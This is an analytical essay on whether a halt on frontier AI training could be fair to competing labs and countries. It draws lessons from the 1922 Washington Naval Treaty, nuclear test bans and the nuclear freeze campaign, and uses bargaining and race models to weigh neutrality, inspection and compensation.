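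Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above the lower limit. Nobody expects these inspectors to be neutral, but requiring both approvals means neither country would have to trust the other's judgement. Either country could also delay the other's work for no good reason, though it would risk retaliation. Companies could hardly do the same, because engineers sent to inspect a competitor would see too many trade secrets, and the inspections might break antitrust law.

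Courts could provide another check, because judges do not depend on the companies for salaries or future jobs. Amodei wrote in November that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough. A court can make a company pay damages for relying on a lenient evaluator, but usually only after somebody has been hurt.

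## What naval and nuclear limits did to leaders and followers

Governments have limited battleships and nuclear tests for years at a time. Critics argued both that these limits helped those behind catch up and that they locked in the lead of those ahead. In the early 1980s, Americans also campaigned for a nuclear freeze, which President Ronald Reagan argued would lock in a Soviet lead. The freeze never took effect.

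### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were competing to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain had the largest navy, the United States had approved the biggest naval expansion in its history, and Japan had voted to build eight of each type of ship. Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), and its government was struggling to pay.

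In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that Britain, the United States and Japan stop building capital ships. The Spectator (1921) summarised his plan as a ten-year building holiday and the scrapping of 66 ships, including unfinished ones. Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10.

The Washington Naval Treaty (*Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922) set long-term limits on capital ships of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. With a few exceptions, the five countries could build new capital ships only to replace old ones, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

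Hughes presented this as close to a freeze. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that the only alternatives were "competition in production or stopping where we are". His experts gave credit for partly built ships and put Japan's strength nearer to 50% of America's than 60%, so he considered 60% generous. He argued that if each country claimed the fleet it thought it needed, they would all be back in a race.

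### Whether Japan's ratio was an insult or a bargain

The Japanese delegation was divided over the offer. Their navy had long believed that it needed at least 70% of American strength. Sadao Asada's *From Washington to London* (1994) reports that Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, insisted that a sovereign country was entitled to equality and that 70% was already a concession. He made the lock-in charge on behalf of a follower, accusing the Americans of trying to freeze the status quo and replace Japanese supremacy in the Far East with their own. On the day Japan accepted 60%, Kato was seen in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

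His superior, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, thought that avoiding war with the United States mattered more than the exact ratio. In return for accepting a smaller fleet, he got a treaty ban on new fortifications and naval bases on most of the three powers' Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would therefore have nowhere nearby to repair and resupply. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

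Many American officers reached the same conclusion and were furious. Captain Dudley Knox argued in *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* (1922) that the United States had given up its position in the western Pacific without a comparable Japanese concession. So officers in both navies believed their own country had lost, though they were measuring different things. Japan was behind in total tonnage but could expect an advantage in the waters where the two fleets would probably fight.

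They also disagreed about what would have happened without a treaty. Buckley (1994), in *The Icarus Factor*, cites an estimate that if all three countries had completed their building programmes, the ratio in 1928 would have been 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan. On those figures, the treaty reduced Japan from 90% of American strength to 60%, which supports Kato Kanji's position. But the estimate assumes that Japan could have paid for its ships and that the Americans would not have ordered more in response. An American account, *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, suggested that less naval competition might save Japan from ruin.

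The United States could certainly have outbuilt Japan, but it is much less clear that it would have. President Warren Harding's administration doubted that Congress would pay even to finish the ships already under construction. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, thinks the United States would probably never have completed its programme, and that Japan would probably have exceeded the 5:3 ratio even if it had. Hughes was therefore trading ships that his country might not have built for real reductions in Japan's plans. The historian Roger Dingman explains in an account for the U.S. Naval Institute that Hughes negotiated well partly because American codebreakers were reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of the terms Tokyo would accept.

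The treaty may not be the only reason the fleets were smaller. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that politics in all three countries was already moving towards the limits the treaty endorsed. This is convincing for the United States, where Congress wanted to save money, but less so for Japan, which gave up 14 unfinished or planned capital ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. Budget pressure would probably have forced Tokyo to cancel some of those ships anyway, but doing so would have been much harder while the Americans kept building.

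### Competition moved to cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty kept the gap in battleships roughly steady, but it limited cruisers only in size, to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and not in number. France had refused limits on smaller warships, and Britain privately wanted more cruisers. Navies soon began building cruisers up to the permitted size.

The American lead in battleships did not extend to cruisers. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of the new heavy cruisers and Japan was building or planning eight, while the United States had laid down only two, as Braisted (1991) reported in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. A conference in Geneva that summer failed to agree on cruiser limits. In 1930 a treaty signed in London allowed Japan just under 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall and slightly more than 60% in heavy cruisers. But the Americans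 agreed to delay finishing some of their heavy cruisers, so Japan would have about 72% as many in 1935.

Japan gained mainly because the United States built less than it was allowed to, although a supporter of the catch-up charge could point to these figures. The 1922 treaty did not stop the United States from building cruisers. Congress authorised eight in 1924 but was slow to pay for them. Andrade also notes that the 1930 treaty allowed the United States to enlarge its fleet while restricting Britain and Japan, but the Americans did not use this opportunity. The 1922 treaty contributed to Japan's gain indirectly, by making cruisers more important and freeing money that navies would otherwise have spent on battleships.

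Both countries also tried to get more out of the ships they were allowed. The Americans turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and put more effort into naval aviation. Japan planned to use large submarines to wear down an approaching American fleet, and trained its crews intensively for night fighting. One such exercise in 1927 ended in a double collision of cruisers, with 120 casualties. Similarly, an AI laboratory that could not start a larger training run would have more reason to invest in better methods.

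### Japan's withdrawal

Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923, and his opponents gradually took control of the navy. The 1930 treaty passed only after a ferocious political struggle in Tokyo. An assassin shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted it, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Its ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, gave the "discontinuance of the ratio system" as a basic aim. Washington refused to concede equality. According to the United Press Association's *America and Japan*, Carl Vinson, who chaired the House naval committee, promised to seek money for five American ships for every three Japan laid down.

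Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and its obligations ended two years later. It secretly built the world's largest battleships. The United States then used its industry to build far more ships than Japan could, as Kato Tomosaburo had feared. The treaty's lower ratio had been a reasonable bargain for Japan as long as the alternative was a serious race with the United States.

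The limits did not by themselves cause the breakdown. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and politicians who favoured restraint risked being murdered. But Dingman argues that years of negotiation had turned navies into measures of status as well as security. Every Japanese officer could see from the published ratio that his country ranked third, and Kato Kanji could use that grievance even while the treaty was helping to keep the American fleet away. A Chinese government that accepted a permanently lower limit on AI might face the same grievance at home.

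### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The United States was well ahead, having conducted more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and built up several times as many warheads. Both sides could continue designing and producing weapons, but they could not test new designs by detonating them.

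On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and conducted more than 50 tests in about two months. One was the largest explosion people have ever caused, at around 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviets did, but waited until the following April to resume atmospheric tests. President John F. Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of secretly preparing to test while still negotiating, and said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

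The nuclear testing moratorium is the best historical support for the claim that a pause helps those behind catch up. It held back both the United States and the Soviet Union during the nearly three years in which neither tested. The Soviet Union then gained several months when testing resumed, because it was ready to test and the United States was not. The United States conducted almost 100 tests in 1962 and kept its large lead in warheads, so the effect on the overall gap was small. If AI laboratories could secretly prepare training runs during a pause, those that did might gain a similar advantage in the first months after it ended.

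### China and the treaty of 1963

In 1963 the same three powers agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground. China, which was still working on its first nuclear weapon, responded by proposing that every country give up nuclear weapons. According to Peking Review (1963), no country would be allowed to use, make, trade or test them. China would have given up only its plans, while the United States and the Soviet Union would have lost their arsenals.

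China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, which the Wilson Center has published, the Chinese government called the 1963 treaty "a big fraud" that tried to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly held by the three nuclear powers". Chinese state media wrote essentially the same thing about Amodei's plan in 2026.

The charge fairly described the treaty's design. The three powers already knew how to test underground, so they could continue under the ban, but a newcomer that complied would have to begin with this more difficult method. China also had reason to suspect the three powers' motives. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would hinder the Chinese programme, and he had his negotiator in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help to limit it.

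But the treaty did not stop China from developing nuclear weapons, because China did not sign it. China tested in the atmosphere and had a hydrogen bomb by June 1967. In August 1963, NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported the Soviet argument that building even two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy, but China bore the cost. The Soviet Union had probably delayed China more by withdrawing its technical help a few years earlier, which resembles today's export controls more than a halt. The treaty did little to slow the leaders either, since the United States and the Soviet Union both conducted most of their tests after 1963, underground.

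### India and the treaty of 1996

By the 1990s, negotiators were trying to ban every nuclear explosion, including underground ones. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, China about 45, and India one, in 1974. India objected that the proposed treaty would still let advanced states refine their weapons with supercomputers and laboratory experiments. Those states could check their simulations against decades of test results that India did not have. India also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date.

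India blocked the test ban treaty at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the Assembly approved it in September 1996 by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. China supported the treaty and signed it, having conducted its last test on 29 July, the date of the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996). China had denounced a less strict test ban before it had the bomb, but it was willing to accept this one after completing its own tests.

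India announced five nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India then declared its own moratorium and said its tests had produced data for computer simulation. It had accused others of trying to keep an advantage, and it now had some of that advantage too.

The treaty has never taken legal effect, because several countries that must ratify it have not, so it could not have legally barred India from testing. But it may have led India to test sooner, for fear of losing the chance. The newly elected Hindu nationalist government also had other reasons to test: it had long wanted an openly nuclear India and was worried about Pakistan and China. India's technical objection to the treaty was still sound. An equivalent AI pause would ban large training runs but let the leading laboratories keep experimenting with models and data that nobody else has.

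### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft to carry them. The idea became a mass movement. Hundreds of thousands of people marched for it in New York in June 1982, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution calling for a freeze.

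Reagan claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would lock in its advantage and remove its incentive to negotiate reductions. He could point to its larger land-based missiles and its new medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, for which NATO had no equivalent yet. The freeze campaign replied that the two sides were roughly equal overall. The United States had more warheads on submarines and better bombers, and either country could destroy the other after absorbing an attack. General John Vessey, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1982, told senators that he would not trade his forces for the Soviet ones.

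Much of the disagreement was about which weapons to count, but even two equal arsenals can be at different stages of replacement. The Soviet Union had deployed many new missiles in the 1970s, and the United States was about to deploy a new generation of its own. A freeze in 1982 would have cancelled American weapons that were nearly ready. Supporters could answer that it would also have stopped the new missiles the Soviet Union was developing.

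The Senate did not support the freeze, and neither government adopted it. Both countries kept building nuclear weapons, and American medium-range missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range weapons. Reagan's admirers credit his build-up for these agreements, and others give more credit to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Because there was no freeze, this history does not show what one would have done.

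Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze, saying the United States was behind, and Trump opposes an AI pause, saying it is ahead. The two positions can be consistent, because a freeze preserves a disadvantage and a one-sided halt gives away an advantage. But a president who wants to keep building can argue against stopping whether his country is ahead or behind, so we should check his claim about who is ahead against other evidence.

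### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Governments could count battleships and detect most nuclear explosions from a distance, but they had trouble measuring navies. In 1927 Britain revealed that it had not been using the treaty's definition of a ton, under which its capital ships came to about 604,000 tons. According to Braisted, this made the real ratio closer to 6:5:3 than 5:5:3. Officials later tried to agree on a formula for comparing cruisers with different guns. One American admiral valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one.

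AI capability has no unit as simple as a ton, and estimates of how far a model lags can differ by months depending on the benchmarks. Inspectors can count chips, but chips, like shipyards, indicate how much could be built rather than what has been built.

A lead in AI may also grow in a way that a lead in warships did not. A navy that lost a year of building lost roughly a year's worth of ships, because its existing ships could not help design better ones. An AI leader delayed just before AI takes over AI research could lose far more. Followers in AI can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, a method called distillation, and Japan had no equivalent.

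The biggest difference from AI is probably that governments decided how many warships to order, even though private shipyards and steel companies built many of them. Hughes could offer to stop building American battleships because the navy was their only American customer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to millions of customers, compete with each other, and can start a new model without a government order. Treaty negotiators also had no reason to protect a small new navy from a large one in the same country. The naval and nuclear cases are therefore useful evidence about rivalry between the United States and China, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether a halt would protect Anthropic from a start-up.

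## Whether a halt can be neutral between competitors

Officers in both the American and Japanese navies thought the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was unfair to their side. A serious AI halt would probably lead to the same dispute, unless it could be designed to leave every competitor's position unchanged. Whether that is possible depends on what "position" means.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

A neutral halt could be one that preserves:

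- the order of the competitors, so that whoever was ahead stays ahead;
- the capability gap between their best models;
- the time lead, in months;
- each party's chance of winning, for instance by being the first to build AI that can take over AI research.

A halt can easily preserve the order of competitors, but that satisfies hardly anyone. If no one may exceed the leader's current level for four months, the leader stays ahead, but its six-month lead shrinks to two months as rivals keep advancing.

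A simple identity connects the gap and the lead:

capability gap = follower's speed × time lead

A follower that gains 10 points a month and needs six months to reach the leader's current level is 60 points behind. If a rule halves the follower's speed to 5 points a month, a gap of 60 points becomes a lead of 12 months, and the lead can stay at six months only if the gap shrinks to 30 points. The gap equals the follower's speed multiplied by the lead in months, so a rule that changes everyone's speed cannot preserve both the gap and the lead while it is in force, unless the competitors are already level.

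Whether a speed limit preserves the capability gap or the leader's lead in time depends on what triggers it. In the earlier numerical model, a limit that started for everyone at once kept the gap the same and lengthened the lead. A limit that applied only above a set capability level kept the lead the same and narrowed the gap, because the follower later faced the same slowdown at the same level. Leaders should therefore prefer a start date and followers a capability threshold, so a legislator who chooses between them is also choosing which side to please.

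The follower's chance of winning can change even when the gap doesn't. Suppose the leader will win in six months unless the follower makes a breakthrough first, and the follower has a 2% chance of one each month. The follower's chance of winning is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Now suppose a speed limit doubles the time the leader needs to twelve months. If it also halves the monthly chance of a breakthrough, the follower's chance of winning stays at about 11%. But if the limit covers only training runs, and breakthroughs come from research that carries on as before, the chance rises to about 22%. Competitors presumably care about this chance more than anything else on the list, but nobody can measure it.

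### Why competitors would dispute even a freeze

The proof doesn't apply to a freeze in place. The time lead is undefined while the follower's speed is zero, but if everyone restarts at their old speed, the gap and the lead are the same as before the freeze. Competitors could still object, because they compare a proposal with what they expect to happen without a deal.

Suppose the leader is at 200 points and gains 10 a month, while the follower is at 140 and gains 15. Without a halt, the follower would be 30 points behind after six months and level after 12. If both halt for six months, the follower is still 60 points behind at the end, 30 more than it would have been. If work then resumes at the same speeds, it draws level six months late. If instead the leader gained 15 a month and the follower 10, the gap would grow to 90 points in six months without a halt, so a halt would leave the leader's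 advantage 30 points smaller than it expected.

In a real negotiation, each side may believe it is the faster one. The leader then expects the gap to be 90 points and the follower expects 30, while the freeze would hold it at 60. Each side therefore concludes that the freeze would leave it 30 points worse off. At most one forecast is right, but nobody can prove which when the agreement is signed. The United States and China are close to this position. Anthropic expects America's advantage in chips to compound, while China Daily reports record-low gaps.

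Agreeing on the forecast wouldn't end the argument. Suppose both sides accept that the follower is gaining, and a mediator splits the difference by letting it climb to 155 points during the freeze, which leaves a gap of 45. The leader complains that its lead has shrunk by 15 points, and the follower complains that it is 15 points worse off than it would have been without a deal. Both are right, but the follower has the better argument because the leader can't keep today's gap by refusing to sign.

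A party can also judge a halt by comparing the result with what it wants. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed a disputed border that China had largely imposed after 1962. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) counts this as a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted while China kept what it held. A Chinese negotiator could similarly describe an AI freeze as a relative loss for China. No halt could meet this standard for every competitor, since each wants to be first.

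### A halt that everyone prefers to no deal

A less demanding standard is that every party should prefer the halt to having no deal, whether or not the halt preserves anyone's position. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to each party, losing it to a rival who builds AI safely is worth 40, and a disaster is worth 0. Without a halt, there is a 20% chance of disaster, and otherwise the leader wins 70% of the time. The expected value of the race is then 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) = 65.6 for the leader and 46.4 for the follower.

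Now suppose a halt cuts the risk of disaster to 5% and the leader's share of the wins to 60%. It is biased against the leader, but it raises the value of the race for both, to 72.2 for the leader and 60.8 for the follower. The table shows how much bias the two would tolerate under different beliefs.

| What the parties believe | Leader's chance of winning, barring disaster, under a halt both would accept |
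|---|---|
| The halt cuts the risk from 20% to 5% | About 48% to 85% |
| The same, but losing is as bad as disaster | About 59% to 75% |
| Only the follower believes there is any risk | 70% to about 85% |
| Neither believes there is any risk | Exactly 70% |

A halt has to be strictly neutral only when neither side sees the danger, and then there is no point in halting anyway. If both sides see it, a deal is possible even if the winner takes everything, as Trump thinks. If only one does, the less frightened side can insist on terms that favour it. A leader who thinks the warnings are exaggerated would reject any halt that reduced its chance of winning even slightly.

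Competitors may fail to agree on a halt even when many possible halts would be acceptable to all of them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at cooperation between states begins with a problem in which several deals would be better for everyone than no deal, but the parties rank them differently. Each can hold out for better terms and bluff about the worst it would accept.

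### When a rival's larger gain is a reason to refuse

The discussion so far has assumed that each party cares only about its own outcome. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states also care about their partners' gains, because no authority protects them from a partner that gains more today and uses the advantage against them later. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much it minds the difference. If a halt is worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China, American satisfaction is 10 − 5k, so the United States refuses if k is above 2.

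*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) attributes this concern with relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. In Powell's model, a rival's larger gain matters when the losses from fighting would be small enough to make war a real option, because the rival could then use its gain for conquest. For AI, this implies that leaders should worry about a halt that helps followers to the extent that a few months' advantage could be used to disarm or coerce a country, but much less if it would only bring more software sales.

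Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states and a weaker one among more. One reason is that a state which refuses to cooperate with one rival may fall behind others that do. The finding suggests that a halt would be hard to agree between the United States and China. It doesn't show that a halt would be easier among the AI companies, several of which compete at or near the frontier. Members of a trade agreement gain on outsiders, but two companies that stop together lose ground to a third that carries on, so extra competitors make a halt harder unless it binds them too.

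Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the parties were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. That would help companies that are willing to stop once they know the others will.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal never settled their dispute over relative gains. In their 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about a rival's gains. For AI, nobody knows k, the weight an actor gives to relative gains, and it may differ greatly between a president, a general and a chief executive.

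### Promises that a stronger party won't keep

A deal can also fail because it changes who will be stronger when the parties next negotiate. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. One reason is that a rising state cannot commit to being moderate later. Its declining rival may attack, even without expecting to be attacked, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rising state has grown stronger.

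In Fearon's model, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases from p₁ now to p₂ in the next period and stays there. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is its cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the states value each period compared with the one before. Suppose δ is 0.9, the rising state's chance goes from 40% to 70%, and war costs the declining state twice what the disputed prize is worth per period. The left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.02, so the declining state attacks. It does so even though both states understand each other perfectly, because no promise about later periods is believable.

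A capability ceiling would put the leader in the position of a declining state. China could promise not to exploit being level with the United States, but it would have little reason to keep that promise once it caught up. A follower asked to accept a freeze has a similar fear if it expects the leader to stockpile chips and methods and then demand more when the freeze ends. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and quarrels over things that affect future bargaining power, which clearly include advanced chips.

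In Fearon's model, states that refuse a settlement go to war, whereas states that refuse a halt normally just keep racing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence. If so, the leader is wrong to assume that without a deal it would win the race unopposed, and it has more reason to accept a halt that narrows its lead.

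The theory is a poor guide to rivalry between American companies. It assumes that no one can enforce agreements, but Anthropic doesn't need to trust OpenAI's promises if a law binds both. Fearon also assumes that a declining state knows it is declining, while the AI powers disagree about who is gaining on whom.

### Inspection that reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states could overcome the fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but often refuse because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

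Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and that failure contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Their theory predicts that some AI limits will be much easier to agree on than others. They compare banning the production of nuclear bomb material, which requires a few large plants, with banning its conversion into weapons, which a state can do quickly and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Big training runs are more like the plants, and research on better methods is more like the weapons work. Inspectors looking for forbidden research would have to read researchers' writing, which would show them the leader's best ideas.

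Inspection is therefore not neutral even if the limit is. A leader whose advantage lies in secret methods could lose it to a follower's inspectors, while a leader whose advantage lies in chips has less to hide. China would worry about other secrets, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most threatening to closed states and at military sites. Their main model has one state that arms and one that inspects, which isn't much like an AI race, but they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can arm.

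Their model also treats arming as a pure expense, so any deal that prevents it creates savings for the parties to share. This assumption fits AI badly because AI companies earn money from the technology a halt would limit. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. An AI halt may therefore save the parties nothing unless it reduces a danger they believe in.

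### A narrower lead and a riskier race

The theories above are about states and weapons, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race directly. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it builds AI successfully, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams.

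If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses safety equal to its capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The reasoning is short:

1. To overtake a leader with safety s, a follower that is Δ behind must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it.
2. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
3. The follower stops trying when these are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e.

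With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.5, the leader takes half of the possible precautions. If a ceiling lets the follower narrow the gap to 0.2 and the race then resumes, the leader takes only a fifth of them, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. This supports Anthropic's argument that a lead allows for caution. But if negotiating the ceiling also made the competitors mind losing less, reducing the enmity to 0.4, the leader would still take half of the precautions. So even in this model, a halt that narrows the gap doesn't necessarily reduce safety.

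Knowing more about teams' capabilities also raises the risk of disaster here. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% if every team knows all of them. If inspectors published accurate rankings during a halt, teams could therefore act more recklessly once the race restarted.

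The model leaves out most of the reason for halting, because its teams choose how careful to be but never learn easier ways to be safe. Amodei hopes to use the extra time to learn them. The model also assumes that every team sees the danger correctly and fears it equally. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would cut precautions no matter how far ahead it was.

### Ways to compensate the losers

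The parties could offset a halt's bias with unequal quotas. In the earlier example, a follower that was gaining could be allowed to reach 170 points during the freeze, leaving it 30 points behind, as it had expected. The leader would object to being frozen while a rival advanced, and safety advocates would object to anyone building more capable models during a halt. The next developer behind the follower would also ask for an allowance. A follower would object to a permanently lower quota, as Japan's navy did, but could more easily defend a temporary allowance to advance faster.

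Payment or access could compensate a competitor that loses ground because of a halt. Baliga and Sjostrom quote an older argument that in most wars, both sides would have been better off if the expected loser had paid the expected winner not to fight. By the same logic, followers should pay the leader under a ceiling, because the leader gives up more. This is the reverse of what most people understand by sharing the benefits of AI. Under a freeze, a follower that was gaining has the better claim to compensation.

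Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions if those were not enough. American officials would worry that access to the best models made distillation easier. Recipient countries would worry that the leader could withdraw access in a later dispute, after they had stopped building their own. Payments between companies for slowing down would look very much like a cartel, so a tax and a public fund would be safer than a private contract.

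Washington could also pair a halt with easier Chinese access to chips, though Amodei would resist this because his plan relies on export controls. Huawei might object too, because it would lose some customers to Nvidia. The exchange is awkward because China could break its promise and resume training at any time, but the US couldn't get the chips back.

Fearon's work on war suggests a partial remedy. Concessions that affect future power are dangerous mainly when even the smallest possible one changes the balance abruptly. Chips are easy to divide, so the United States could deliver them in small batches while inspectors confirmed that China was complying. That would not work for a concession that took a follower straight to AI that can do its own research, because such a concession may be impossible to divide.

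A fixed expiry date limits how much anyone can lose and makes the terms easier to settle. In a 1998 paper, Fearon shows that when the sides expect to deal with each other for longer, an agreement is easier to enforce because cheats have more to lose, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for longer. He thinks this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War. A two-year halt should therefore be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one, but harder to enforce towards the end, when a cheat has little cooperation left to lose.

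If a halt has a fixed expiry date, whoever expects to be weaker on that date will object to it, and others will use it as leverage. The New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons was due to expire on 5 February 2021. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts wanted only a short extension, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith about further limits, including on weapons the treaty didn't cover. The Biden administration extended the treaty unconditionally for five years. Scher and colleagues would reject a fixed date because they want their agreement to last until the danger has passed.

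Finally, competitors could agree on a rule before they know who will be ahead. A company that might be either leading or following in two years has reason to want a rule that treats both positions fairly. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed places once, so a rule that takes effect when any company's model reaches a future threshold might seem fair to both. Today's leader would object most, since it is most likely to reach the threshold first. The United States and China would be harder to persuade, because the United States has led throughout and expects to keep leading.

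The uncertainty has to be shared for this to work. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but they couldn't prove their strength without revealing how they planned to use it. A laboratory with a strong unreleased model has the same problem. If each side privately believes it is doing better than its rival thinks, uncertainty makes both hold out.

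Political uncertainty may sometimes help rivals reach an agreement. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises a book arguing that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. With the Democrats about to take over Congress, Beijing can't be sure what American AI policy will be in two years. It might accept a modest agreement now, or wait for a better one.

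### Whether neutrality should be a condition at all

People who think AI could kill everyone may find this concern with who is ahead absurd. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, because they think racing is worse and that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. On that view, a government that refuses a halt because it would finish second is risking its own people's lives for a better position.

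The usual reply is that nobody will sign a halt that puts them at a disadvantage, so fairness between competitors is a practical necessity whether or not it matters morally. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that two sides must be open to a nuclear weapons deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Even Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, would end it rather than lose to China.

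But the reply proves only that each signatory must prefer the halt to no deal, which is a weaker condition than neutrality. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that governments have historically pursued several of them at once, as the Nixon administration did in negotiating the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Governments evidently sign agreements that they hope will favour them, and two governments can each hope to be favoured by the same agreement.

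The more danger the parties see, the more bias they would accept. In the table above, the acceptable range was widest when both parties feared a disaster and disappeared when neither did. Evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for careful balancing. But it can backfire if only one side finds it convincing, because the other can then wait for the frightened party to offer more.

The argument about signatures applies to governments because they can refuse to sign. A company can't refuse a law, so Congress could impose a halt that left Anthropic or a start-up worse off. Smaller countries might have little more choice about a deal between the United States and China. The fact that everyone who signed was better off doesn't justify binding those who were never asked, and the case for compensating them has to rest on fairness.
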